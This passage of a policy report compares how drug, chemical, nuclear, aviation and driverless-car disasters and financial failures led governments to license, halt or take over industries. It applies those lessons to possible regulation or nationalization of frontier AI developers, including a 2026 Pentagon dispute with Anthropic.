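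The new law introduced full licensing. Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago* that a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. The agency had to approve each new drug, and the company had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe.

Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the existing safety rule. Other parts of the law addressed the disaster more directly, especially closer supervision of drug trials and the requirement for patients' informed consent. Kefauver's patent proposals, which he had hoped would lower prices, did not become law. The deaths before the 1938 law led to a new clause aimed at what had gone wrong, whereas thalidomide mostly helped to pass measures that Kefauver had drafted for other reasons. The content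 of a pending bill can therefore matter more than the details of the disaster.

### Britain's slower path

Britain had hundreds of surviving thalidomide victims, many more than the United States, but Parliament did not pass a licensing law, the Medicines Act, until October 1968. Ministers had no general power to keep a new medicine off the market, and Parliament had no pending bill like Kefauver's. In 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and companies agreed to seek its clearance voluntarily, which probably made a law seem less urgent. West Germany, which had about half of the known victims worldwide, passed a full licensing law only in 1976.

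The number of victims at home did not determine how quickly countries legislated. West Germany had the most victims but did not act first, and Congress acted faster than Parliament even though the United States had the fewest. Congress was faster partly because it was strengthening an existing system, while Parliament had to create one.

### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. At least 2,000 people died within days, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of other chemicals in August 1985 sent more than a hundred people to the hospital. As with thalidomide, the mass casualties happened abroad, and the harm in the United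 States was much smaller.

The main federal response was the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of October 1986. It required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they held, and many had to report each year how much they had released. Local authorities had to plan for accidents. In 1990 Congress also required companies to prepare accident-prevention plans. Neither law required companies to get federal approval before producing or storing a chemical like methyl isocyanate.

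Several differences from the drug cases could explain this. Congress was already renewing Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste, and disclosure rules fitted easily into that bill. Licensing would have affected thousands of working factories, whereas the 1938 clause applied only to new drugs, so few companies risked existing sales. No federal agency approved the safety of individual chemical plants. Everyone agreed that the gas had come from the plant, but Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, which made it easier to see the disaster as one person's crime.

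### What the cases have in common

| | Elixir, United States | Thalidomide, United States | Thalidomide, Britain | Bhopal, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the country that acted | 105 deaths, including 34 children | About 17 injured babies | Hundreds of surviving victims | More than 100 people in hospital after a separate leak |
| Time to an agreed cause | Days for the product, weeks for the ingredient | About five years | About five years | Days for the gas; responsibility remained in dispute |
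| Visibility | National warnings in newspapers and on radio | Low until July 1962, then very high | Considerable in 1962; main press campaign in 1972 | Very high |
| Existing powers | Seizure for misbranding | Refusal of unsafe new drugs | No general power over new medicines | Pollution and workplace rules |
| Pending bill | Food and drug bill, since 1933 | Kefauver's bill, since 1961 | None | Superfund renewal |
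| Law | Safety tests before sale | Government approval before sale | Licensing | Disclosure and emergency planning |
| Months to law | 8 | 11 from Lenz's warning, 3 from the newspaper story | 83 | 22 |

Both American drug laws came soon after the disasters because a suitable bill was already before Congress and an agency already did similar work. By 1962 companies had filed 13,000 new-drug applications, according to the FDA's *Part III*, so mandatory approval changed a familiar procedure. In both cases the proposed rule was also an obvious answer to the disaster as the public understood it, even though the effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide. It is much less obvious how a permit would have prevented the Bhopal leak, which came from a factory that had been running for years. The number of victims does not explain the differences between these cases, but four cases are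 too few to show which of the other conditions matters most.

Thalidomide shows that harm abroad and a near miss at home can be enough to bring about licensing, but conditions were unusually favorable because the step was fairly small and the harm abroad was very large. The scale of that harm makes the case poor evidence that a near miss with few victims anywhere would have the same effect. Even so, the foreign victims had hardly any influence on Congress for eight months after Lenz's warning. Kefauver's bill began to move only when a newspaper reported how close Americans had come to the same disaster.

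The United States has several pending AI bills but no agency that routinely decides whether a model may go on sale. In that respect, its AI regulation is closer to British drug regulation in 1961 than to American drug regulation in 1962. A disaster on the scale of thalidomide might at first bring only a voluntary clearance scheme like the one Britain adopted.

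## Accidents that led to halts in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

Regulators of reactors, airliners and driverless cars can often refuse permission, as Frances Kelsey did when she refused to approve thalidomide, and many can also stop a machine already in use. Accidents in these industries are therefore good evidence of how bad an event has to be before officials use their power to order a halt.

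### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam for more than two hours. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another vessel, which was high. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system had too much water, and about half of the core melted.

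Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was less than 100 millirem, about what local people receive from natural sources in a year.

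Many people were still frightened. On the third day, NRC staff mistook a radiation reading taken above the plant for one taken off the site and recommended an evacuation. They soon withdrew the recommendation, but Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. His advice applied to a few thousand people, but around 140,000 left. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. In the film, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. After the accident, the company that ran the plant made reassuring statements that it had to take back.

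President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. They reported in October 1979, and the NRC's own inquiry largely agreed with them, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet. Settling the cause therefore took about seven months. Kemeny's commission blamed poor training, confusing controls and complacency at the NRC more than the faulty valve. The industry was relieved that the commission did not ask for a moratorium on new plants, according to *Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, a hostile commentary on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's website.

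The NRC needed no new law to pause licensing and keep reactors shut after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It stopped issuing new operating licences and made the pause formal that autumn. A record that the NRC (2024) released shows an official answering a December 1979 complaint to Carter about the "moratorium". The agency granted its next low-power licence in February 1980 and its next full-power licence in August. In the spring of 1979 it had also ordered several reactors of the same make to stay shut while their owners made changes, most of them for only weeks. On July 2 it ordered the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to stay shut indefinitely, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985.

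### Did the accident end American reactor building?

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* sets out the usual argument that safety rules made after the accident raised costs and construction times so much that nuclear power could no longer compete. The NRC did add many rules, and some applied to plants already half built.

American reactor orders collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which counts against the accident as the cause of the halt. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that in the second half of 1974 they deferred about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine units. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no reactor construction started between 1977 and 2013. Hultman and Koomey's *Three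 Mile Island* (2013) calculates that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Economic conditions explain much of nuclear power's early decline. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reviews research that found annual growth in demand for large power stations fell from 6–7% to 1–2% after the 1973 oil crisis. Inflation and high interest rates hurt nuclear plants most, because nearly all of their costs come before they sell any electricity.

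The Three Mile Island accident probably still made the decline in reactor orders worse. Utilities cancelled 51 reactors between 1980 and 1984, according to *40 Years After the Three Mile Island Nuclear Disaster* (2019), a press release from the anti-nuclear group NIRS. Nobody can say how many of these would have survived without the accident, or whether orders would have recovered in the 1980s. But utilities also finished dozens of plants, and the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. The government's halt on licences lasted 11 to 17 months, depending on which licence one counts. The gap of more than three decades in new construction resulted mostly from utilities' decisions, so it is poor evidence that an accident without deaths can cause a long halt.

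### The claim of a 72 percent fall

An article about AI policy in Just Security, an online law and policy forum, associates the Three Mile Island accident with "a 72 percent decline in nuclear reactor construction globally". It adds that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

These figures probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) described a database of every nuclear power plant that countries built between 1965 and 2000, along with nearly 75 accidents. *Splitting Atoms* (2012), his later analysis of 129 countries over the same years, concluded that major accidents make countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries without nuclear power.

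Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a country started building a reactor in a given year. Its variables for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl mark the years after each accident. Because a country that starts six reactors in a year counts the same as a country that starts one, the model doesn't measure changes in the number of reactors started. The accident variables also reflect anything else that changed at about the same time and isn't in the model.

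Csereklyei measured the capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island. Construction starts worldwide had already dropped significantly from 1977. They averaged about 19 a year from the mid-1960s through the early 1980s, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. A 72 percent fall from that average would have left about five a year, but countries together began well over ten a year between 1980 and 1982, so the figure is wrong as a description of world construction, though it may be a fair reading of one model's output.

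The evidence on Chernobyl is much more consistent. Csereklyei found a worldwide effect that wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found an immediate and lasting fall in the growth of nuclear power, mostly in democracies.

### How many people Chernobyl and Fukushima killed

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 killed two workers on the spot, and another 28 people died soon afterwards, according to Oursler's *Is the World Finally Ready for Nuclear Energy?* Larger figures are projections of later cancer deaths. The estimate of 4,000 that Russell uses covers about 600,000 of the most exposed people, and the World Health Organization's estimate of 9,000 adds several million who received smaller doses. Doctors cannot identify most of these deaths, because a cancer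 caused by radiation looks like any other. Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people in 1986 and more than 200,000 later, but there is no reliable count of deaths from the moves.

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people along the coast, but nobody died of radiation in the following days. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* still states that radiation from commercial reactor accidents has killed nobody except at Chernobyl. Projections of later cancer deaths range from an undetectable number to about a thousand. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath, many of them among old people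 evacuated from hospitals and care homes. Some of those deaths were due to the earthquake, but the evacuation very probably killed more people than the radiation has.

Most governments that decided on a halt did so before anyone knew these figures.

### Why Italy, Germany and Japan stopped reactors and France did not

The Soviet Union had the most deaths from a nuclear accident but not the longest halt. Its government waited 36 hours to tell local residents about the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, and restarted another reactor there that October. The plant's last reactor ran until 2000.

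Italy had no confirmed deaths from Chernobyl, but it gave up nuclear power. In November 1987, nineteen months after the explosion, Italians voted in a referendum against the laws that supported the industry. The government then closed the country's few plants, the last in 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected it in a second referendum three months after Fukushima.

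Germany's government decided in 2010 to let its reactors run longer. Within four days of the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month shutdown of the oldest ones, under a clause of the existing nuclear law covering dangers to life and health. Courts later ruled the order against one plant unlawful, but by then the plant had already shut. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014) reports that Germany shut 8 of its 17 plants within months and planned to close the rest by 2022. Parliament made the closures permanent by law that summer, and the last three reactors stopped in April 2023. The crisis overlapped with a state election in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

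Japan halted nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident without banning it. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one company to close its Hamaoka plant, and it did, although he had no legal power to order it. The other reactors stopped one after another for the inspections that Japanese law required about every thirteen months. The government and local governors then kept the whole industry shut by withholding the permission that reactors needed to restart. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that all 54 reactors were offline a year after the accident. Two ran again from the summer of 2012, but none ran from September 2013 until August 2015.

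In France, too, a poll in the months after Fukushima found that 57% wanted to end the country's reliance on nuclear power, according to PBS's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global “Nuclear Renaissance”?* President Nicolas Sarkozy promised to review every plant but refused to consider giving them up. France got more than 75% of its electricity from its 58 reactors, while Germany got about 18% from nuclear power and Italy had got only a few percent. Japan halted its reactors even though they had supplied 30% of its electricity and it paid heavily for imported gas during the halt, but the accident had happened there. Comparing these four countries suggests that the cost of stopping matters at least as much as public opinion, although they also differ in their party systems and in the strength of their anti-nuclear movements.

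Sweden shows that politicians' own interests matter too. After Three Mile Island, a foreign accident with no deaths, its government called a referendum that led to a promise to close every reactor by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarizes, concludes that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that party leaders called it mainly for short-term political reasons. The state then allowed new reactors to start up. Chernobyl dropped fallout on Sweden and put the government under far more public pressure, but the ruling coalition did not speed up the closures, and Sweden still has nuclear plants.

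Rival industries can also use an accident. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that only then did their donations become associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Both groups already opposed nuclear power and the accident gave them a better argument, but neither finding proves that the money or the unions changed the outcome.

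Elsewhere Fukushima changed little. Within weeks of the accident, Fuhrmann warned that it might be premature to expect a large effect. The number of reactors proposed, planned or begun worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year after it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

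Nobody grounded the plane after the crash, but nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a failure. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The agency judged that the instructions made the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software.

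On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the model the next day, citing similarities to the Lion Air crash. Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed within about a day. On the evening of March 12, the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one the following afternoon, a few hours after Canada did.

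The Ethiopian crash killed fewer people than the Lion Air crash, so its death toll cannot explain the stronger response. After the Lion Air crash in October, Boeing's defenders could blame the airline, which had a poor safety record and had kept the plane in service after repeated sensor trouble. Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation, and its plane was four months old. The plane had also climbed and dived in much the same way as Lion Air's, so bad maintenance in Indonesia was a poor explanation for both crashes. The FAA's estimate implied roughly one crash every three years for the fleet that Boeing expected to build, but the second crash came less than five months after the first, when less than a tenth of that fleet was flying. The combined toll of 346 may also have mattered, and two crashes are too few to separate its effect from that of the similarities between them.

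The FAA said it was the last to ground the MAX because it was waiting for data. On March 13 satellite tracking and a part from the wreckage linked the two crashes. Other regulators had already grounded the plane because the crashes looked similar, without waiting for an explanation. The FAA also had more at stake, because it had certified the plane after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and a grounding would call that judgement into question. Boeing's chief executive had telephoned President Trump to say that the plane was safe. But in January 2013 the agency had grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures in nine days, although nobody had died. That grounding was much cheaper, because only about 50 of those planes were in service, compared with nearly 400 MAXs.

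The American halt on Boeing 737 MAX flights lasted 20 months, and Chinese airlines did not resume regular passenger flights with the plane until January 2023. Any country could ban the plane from its own airspace, so the American regulator's reluctance delayed the worldwide halt by only a day or two.

### Uber in Arizona and Cruise in California

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, and the employee behind the wheel was watching a television show on her phone.

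Uber stopped its tests in every city within a day. Governor Doug Ducey, who had attracted the company to Arizona with light regulation, suspended its testing there on March 26, after police released video of the crash. Arizona did not require a special permit for tests with a human behind the wheel, so Ducey relied on his authority over the state's transportation department. His order had little immediate effect because Uber had already stopped, and it applied only to Uber, so other companies went on testing. Uber closed its Arizona operation two months later and never tested there again.

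California, by contrast, had a permit system. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department says the staff showed a video that ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The department received the full recording on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that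 the company had misrepresented safety information.

The department probably would not have suspended Cruise's permits if the company had not withheld information. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had only asked the company to halve its fleet. But its October order cited safety as well as the withheld information, and dragging an injured woman was a worse failure than anything it had seen from Cruise before. The suspension applied only to Cruise, and its competitors kept operating. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the country. It never got the permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

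Federal investigators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers who misused Tesla's Autopilot, but this led to a software recall in December 2023 rather than a halt. Cruise, by contrast, lost its permits over a crash in which its cars injured one person. A human driver is supposed to supervise Autopilot, so Tesla needed no driverless permit that California could take away.

Withholding information can delay a halt rather than hasten it. Boeing employees misled the FAA about MCAS before the agency approved the 737 MAX, and that helped keep the plane flying until the second crash. Withholding information seems to hurt a company mainly when an official discovers it soon after an accident and can suspend the company's permit. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but they have no permit that an official could suspend.

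### Most of the halts used existing powers

| Response | Deaths | Time to an agreed cause | Power | Time to the halt | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing pause after Three Mile Island | None | 7 months | Existing | At once in practice | New reactors nationwide | 11 to 17 months |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | None | 7 months | Existing | 3 months | One undamaged reactor | 6 years |
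| Italy after Chernobyl | About 30 early, thousands projected; none confirmed in Italy | Days for the plant, years for its design flaws | Referendum and later decisions | 19 months to the vote | All plants | Permanent so far |
| Germany's first shutdown after Fukushima | No early radiation deaths | Hours for the tsunami, over a year for human failings | Existing, though courts later disagreed | 4 days | 8 reactors | 3 months, then permanent |
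| Germany's final closure | As above | As above | New law | About 4 months | All 17 reactors | Permanent |
| Japan after Fukushima | One accepted radiation death; over 2,300 in the aftermath | As above | Existing inspection rules, plus requests | 14 months until all had stopped | All reactors | Over 3 years for most |
| France after Fukushima | As above | As above | Existing, unused | No halt | None | None |
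| 737 MAX, first crash | 189 | Weeks for the software, a year for the full report | Existing, unused | No halt | None | None |
| 737 MAX, second crash | 157 | 3 days for the link to the first | Existing | 1 to 3 days | Worldwide | 20 months in the US |
| Uber | 1 | Days for the car, 20 months for the full report | Existing | 8 days | One company in one state | Never resumed there |
| Cruise | None | Under 2 weeks | Existing permit | 22 days | One company's driverless cars in one state | Permits never restored |

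Officials used powers they held or claimed to hold to bring about seven of the nine halts in the table. Of those seven, only the grounding of the 737 MAX followed an accident in which the technology itself directly killed more than one person. These counts are weak evidence of how likely a halt is after an accident, since the cases were chosen mostly because they led to one. Sarkozy had the same kind of power as Merkel and did not use it, and every aviation regulator let the MAX keep flying after its first crash killed 189 people.

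Italy's and Germany's final nuclear closures were the only halts that needed a new decision by voters or a legislature, and the only permanent ones to cover a whole industry. Both countries had a long-standing anti-nuclear movement and other ways to generate electricity. The suspension of Fable 5 was a narrow halt under an existing legal power, like most of those in the table. A lasting halt to frontier AI would be more like closing the reactors in France, which relies heavily on them, and would become harder as more of the economy came to depend on the models.

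## When governments take control of an industry

Governments usually nationalize an industry to keep it running, so the events that lead to a takeover may differ from those that lead to a halt. The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX, for example, did not want to take over Boeing.

### Atomic energy in 1946

The US government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program under the Army. Companies such as DuPont ran the government-owned plants under contract. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of almost all the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it.

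The US government's monopoly on atomic energy came about almost entirely because of the technology's military value. No company was failing, and no customers yet depended on atomic energy. Radiation accidents at Los Alamos killed two physicists in 1945 and 1946, with no visible effect on the debate. The bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the United States had dropped them on purpose, and Congress treated the deaths mainly as proof of what the weapon could do. Legislators argued about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy and hardly considered private ownership.

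Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 1946 the US government already owned the nuclear plants and had almost nobody to expropriate, whereas private investors own the frontier AI developers. Congress first created a government monopoly, then let companies own reactors under license in 1954, when it wanted a civilian nuclear industry.

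### Airport screening after September 11

Before September 2001, U.S. airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired contractors to do it. The contractors paid low wages, and at many large airports the whole staff turned over more than once a year. Screeners had missed weapons in federal tests for years. After a bomb on Pan Am Flight 103 killed 270 people in 1988, Congress tightened security rules but left screening to the airlines.

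The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people. A month later the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make airport screeners federal employees. The House at first preferred to let the president keep contractors, but the two chambers compromised, and President Bush signed the law on November 19, just under ten weeks after the attacks. A new agency, the Transportation Security Administration, took over screening at all but five airports within a year.

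Deaths mattered more in the takeover of airport screening than in any of the others. But they came from a deliberate attack by a foreign enemy, which made screening look like part of national defense. It is unclear whether bad screening caused them, since federal rules at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. The country also depended on air travel, and many passengers were afraid to fly. Financial failure played little part. The airlines were in serious financial trouble, but Congress gave them money and left them in private hands. It took over only the screening, which earned the airlines nothing and they had little reason to defend.

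### Railtrack

Britain sold its railway tracks to private investors in 1996 as a company called Railtrack. On October 17, 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions, which disrupted trains across the country for months. Repairs and compensation to train companies cost it hundreds of millions of pounds, while the cost of upgrading the main line from London to Glasgow was rising far beyond the original estimate.

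In October 2001 the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused to give Railtrack more money and asked the High Court to put it into administration, a form of insolvency. He used a power in the 1993 law that privatized the railways. A year later Network Rail, a not-for-profit company, bought the business. Ministers insisted that Network Rail was private although the government backed its debts, and official statisticians did not class it as part of the government until 2014.

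The Hatfield crash revealed a fault that could be anywhere in the network, and looking for it helped to ruin Railtrack. The government could not let the company close, because trains had no other tracks to run on. A crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London had killed 31 people a year earlier and Railtrack had stayed private, so the death toll cannot explain the takeover. The tracks' military value played no part, but politics may have, since many in the governing Labour Party had opposed privatization. Shareholders sued, claiming that Byers had engineered the collapse, but they lost.

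### Northern Rock, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, lined up to withdraw their savings after learning that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. Ministers guaranteed the deposits and spent five months looking for a private buyer. In February 2008 Parliament passed a nationalization law in three days. The government took over the bank, and its shareholders received nothing.

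Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy mortgages from lenders, owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of home loans, nearly half of the national total. In July 2008 Congress gave a new regulator the power to take control of them, and the regulator did so less than six weeks later. The Treasury also received the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares.

Both governments acted because a failure would have hurt millions of savers or borrowers. Nobody had died, and neither takeover had a military purpose. But insolvency does not always bring a takeover. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt eight days after the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Officials said they had no legal power to save it.

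| | Atomic energy | Airport screening | Railtrack | Northern Rock | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths beforehand | Over 100,000, in deliberate bombings | Nearly 3,000, in an attack | 4, in an accident | None | None |
| Military value | Decisive | High, as defense against attack | None | None | None |
| Financial failure | None | Airlines in trouble, but not the reason | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
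| Dependence on the service | None yet | High | Very high | High | Very high |
| Legal route | New law | New law | Existing power | New law | Law passed weeks earlier |
| Time to control | Already in government hands | 10 weeks to the law | 12 months to administration | 5 months | Under 6 weeks from the law |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government probably came closest to taking control of an AI developer's model during a contract dispute in which nobody had died. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 and later demanded it for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

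Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The 1950 act lets a president direct companies to put national security needs first. Days later Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

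The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, and the courts reached different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that the earlier proposal would have treated the company as essential to national security, which was inconsistent with calling it a threat. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

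Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

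The designation is not nationalization. Anthropic still owns Claude, decides what Claude will do and sells it to other customers. The export order that suspended Fable 5 in June was not nationalization either, because the government stopped the model without taking it over. The Defense Production Act proposal is harder to classify. Moving a government order to the front of the queue leaves a company's owners in charge. But if the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to hand over a version of Claude without its two restrictions, officials would have decided how to use that version. The government would then have had operational control of a model, though not of the company.

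### Stakes, charters and calls for public ownership

In June 2026 Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss giving the public a financial stake in their companies. OpenAI then proposed to give the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). By late November the administration held stakes in 41 companies and Trump was considering one in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A 5% stake would not let the government run OpenAI, but the rights that come with a share can matter more than the size of the holding. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters.

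The government can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and Trump said he had "convinced" the board to do it. The *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage, but a Pentagon official said those discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Influence over one appointment is not operational control, but Trump gave a strategic reason for it, saying that the United States needed Huang at Nvidia to maintain its lead over China in AI (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*).

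A June bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a new public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). If the fund could vote those shares, this would come very close to nationalization. Sanders justified the bill as a way to "reclaim what was stolen from us" (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*), an argument about wealth that doesn't depend on a disaster.

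The Sanders–Casar ban would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This would be licensing rather than public ownership. Representative Pramila Jayapal's bill would also require approval before release, along with a public charter for every AI company, government testing and a government-controlled kill switch, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. The kill switch would let officials stop a model but not decide what it works on.

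Calls for a takeover come mostly from commentators. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize AI companies because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to such ideas in general, and says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. The best-known proposal for a government project came in November 2024 from a commission that advises Congress on China. The commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, but the government would have paid private companies under contract rather than taking them over.

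### Could an AI company fail like Railtrack?

Some AI companies have borrowed heavily. Horowitz's column against bailouts, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023, involving about $650 billion of debt, in which companies helped to finance their own customers or suppliers. Some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, yielded almost 18% in November, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'*. A loss that large does not make a company insolvent while investors keep providing money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

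Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that Casar and Representative Maxine Waters have drafted a House resolution that would refuse extra federal money to companies ruined by an AI crash. The resolution would make a rescue harder but not necessarily rule out a government takeover. Northern Rock's shareholders lost everything when the British government took over the bank, and Ackerman wants roughly the same outcome for the owners of AI companies.

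The stronger reason to doubt this route is that customers can usually switch to another company's model. Even the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems. If a single developer went bankrupt, the government might therefore let it fail, as the US did with Lehman Brothers, rather than step in, as Britain did with Railtrack. It would have more reason to step in if several developers failed together, or if a foreign buyer wanted a model with military value.

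### Accident deaths and the path to a takeover

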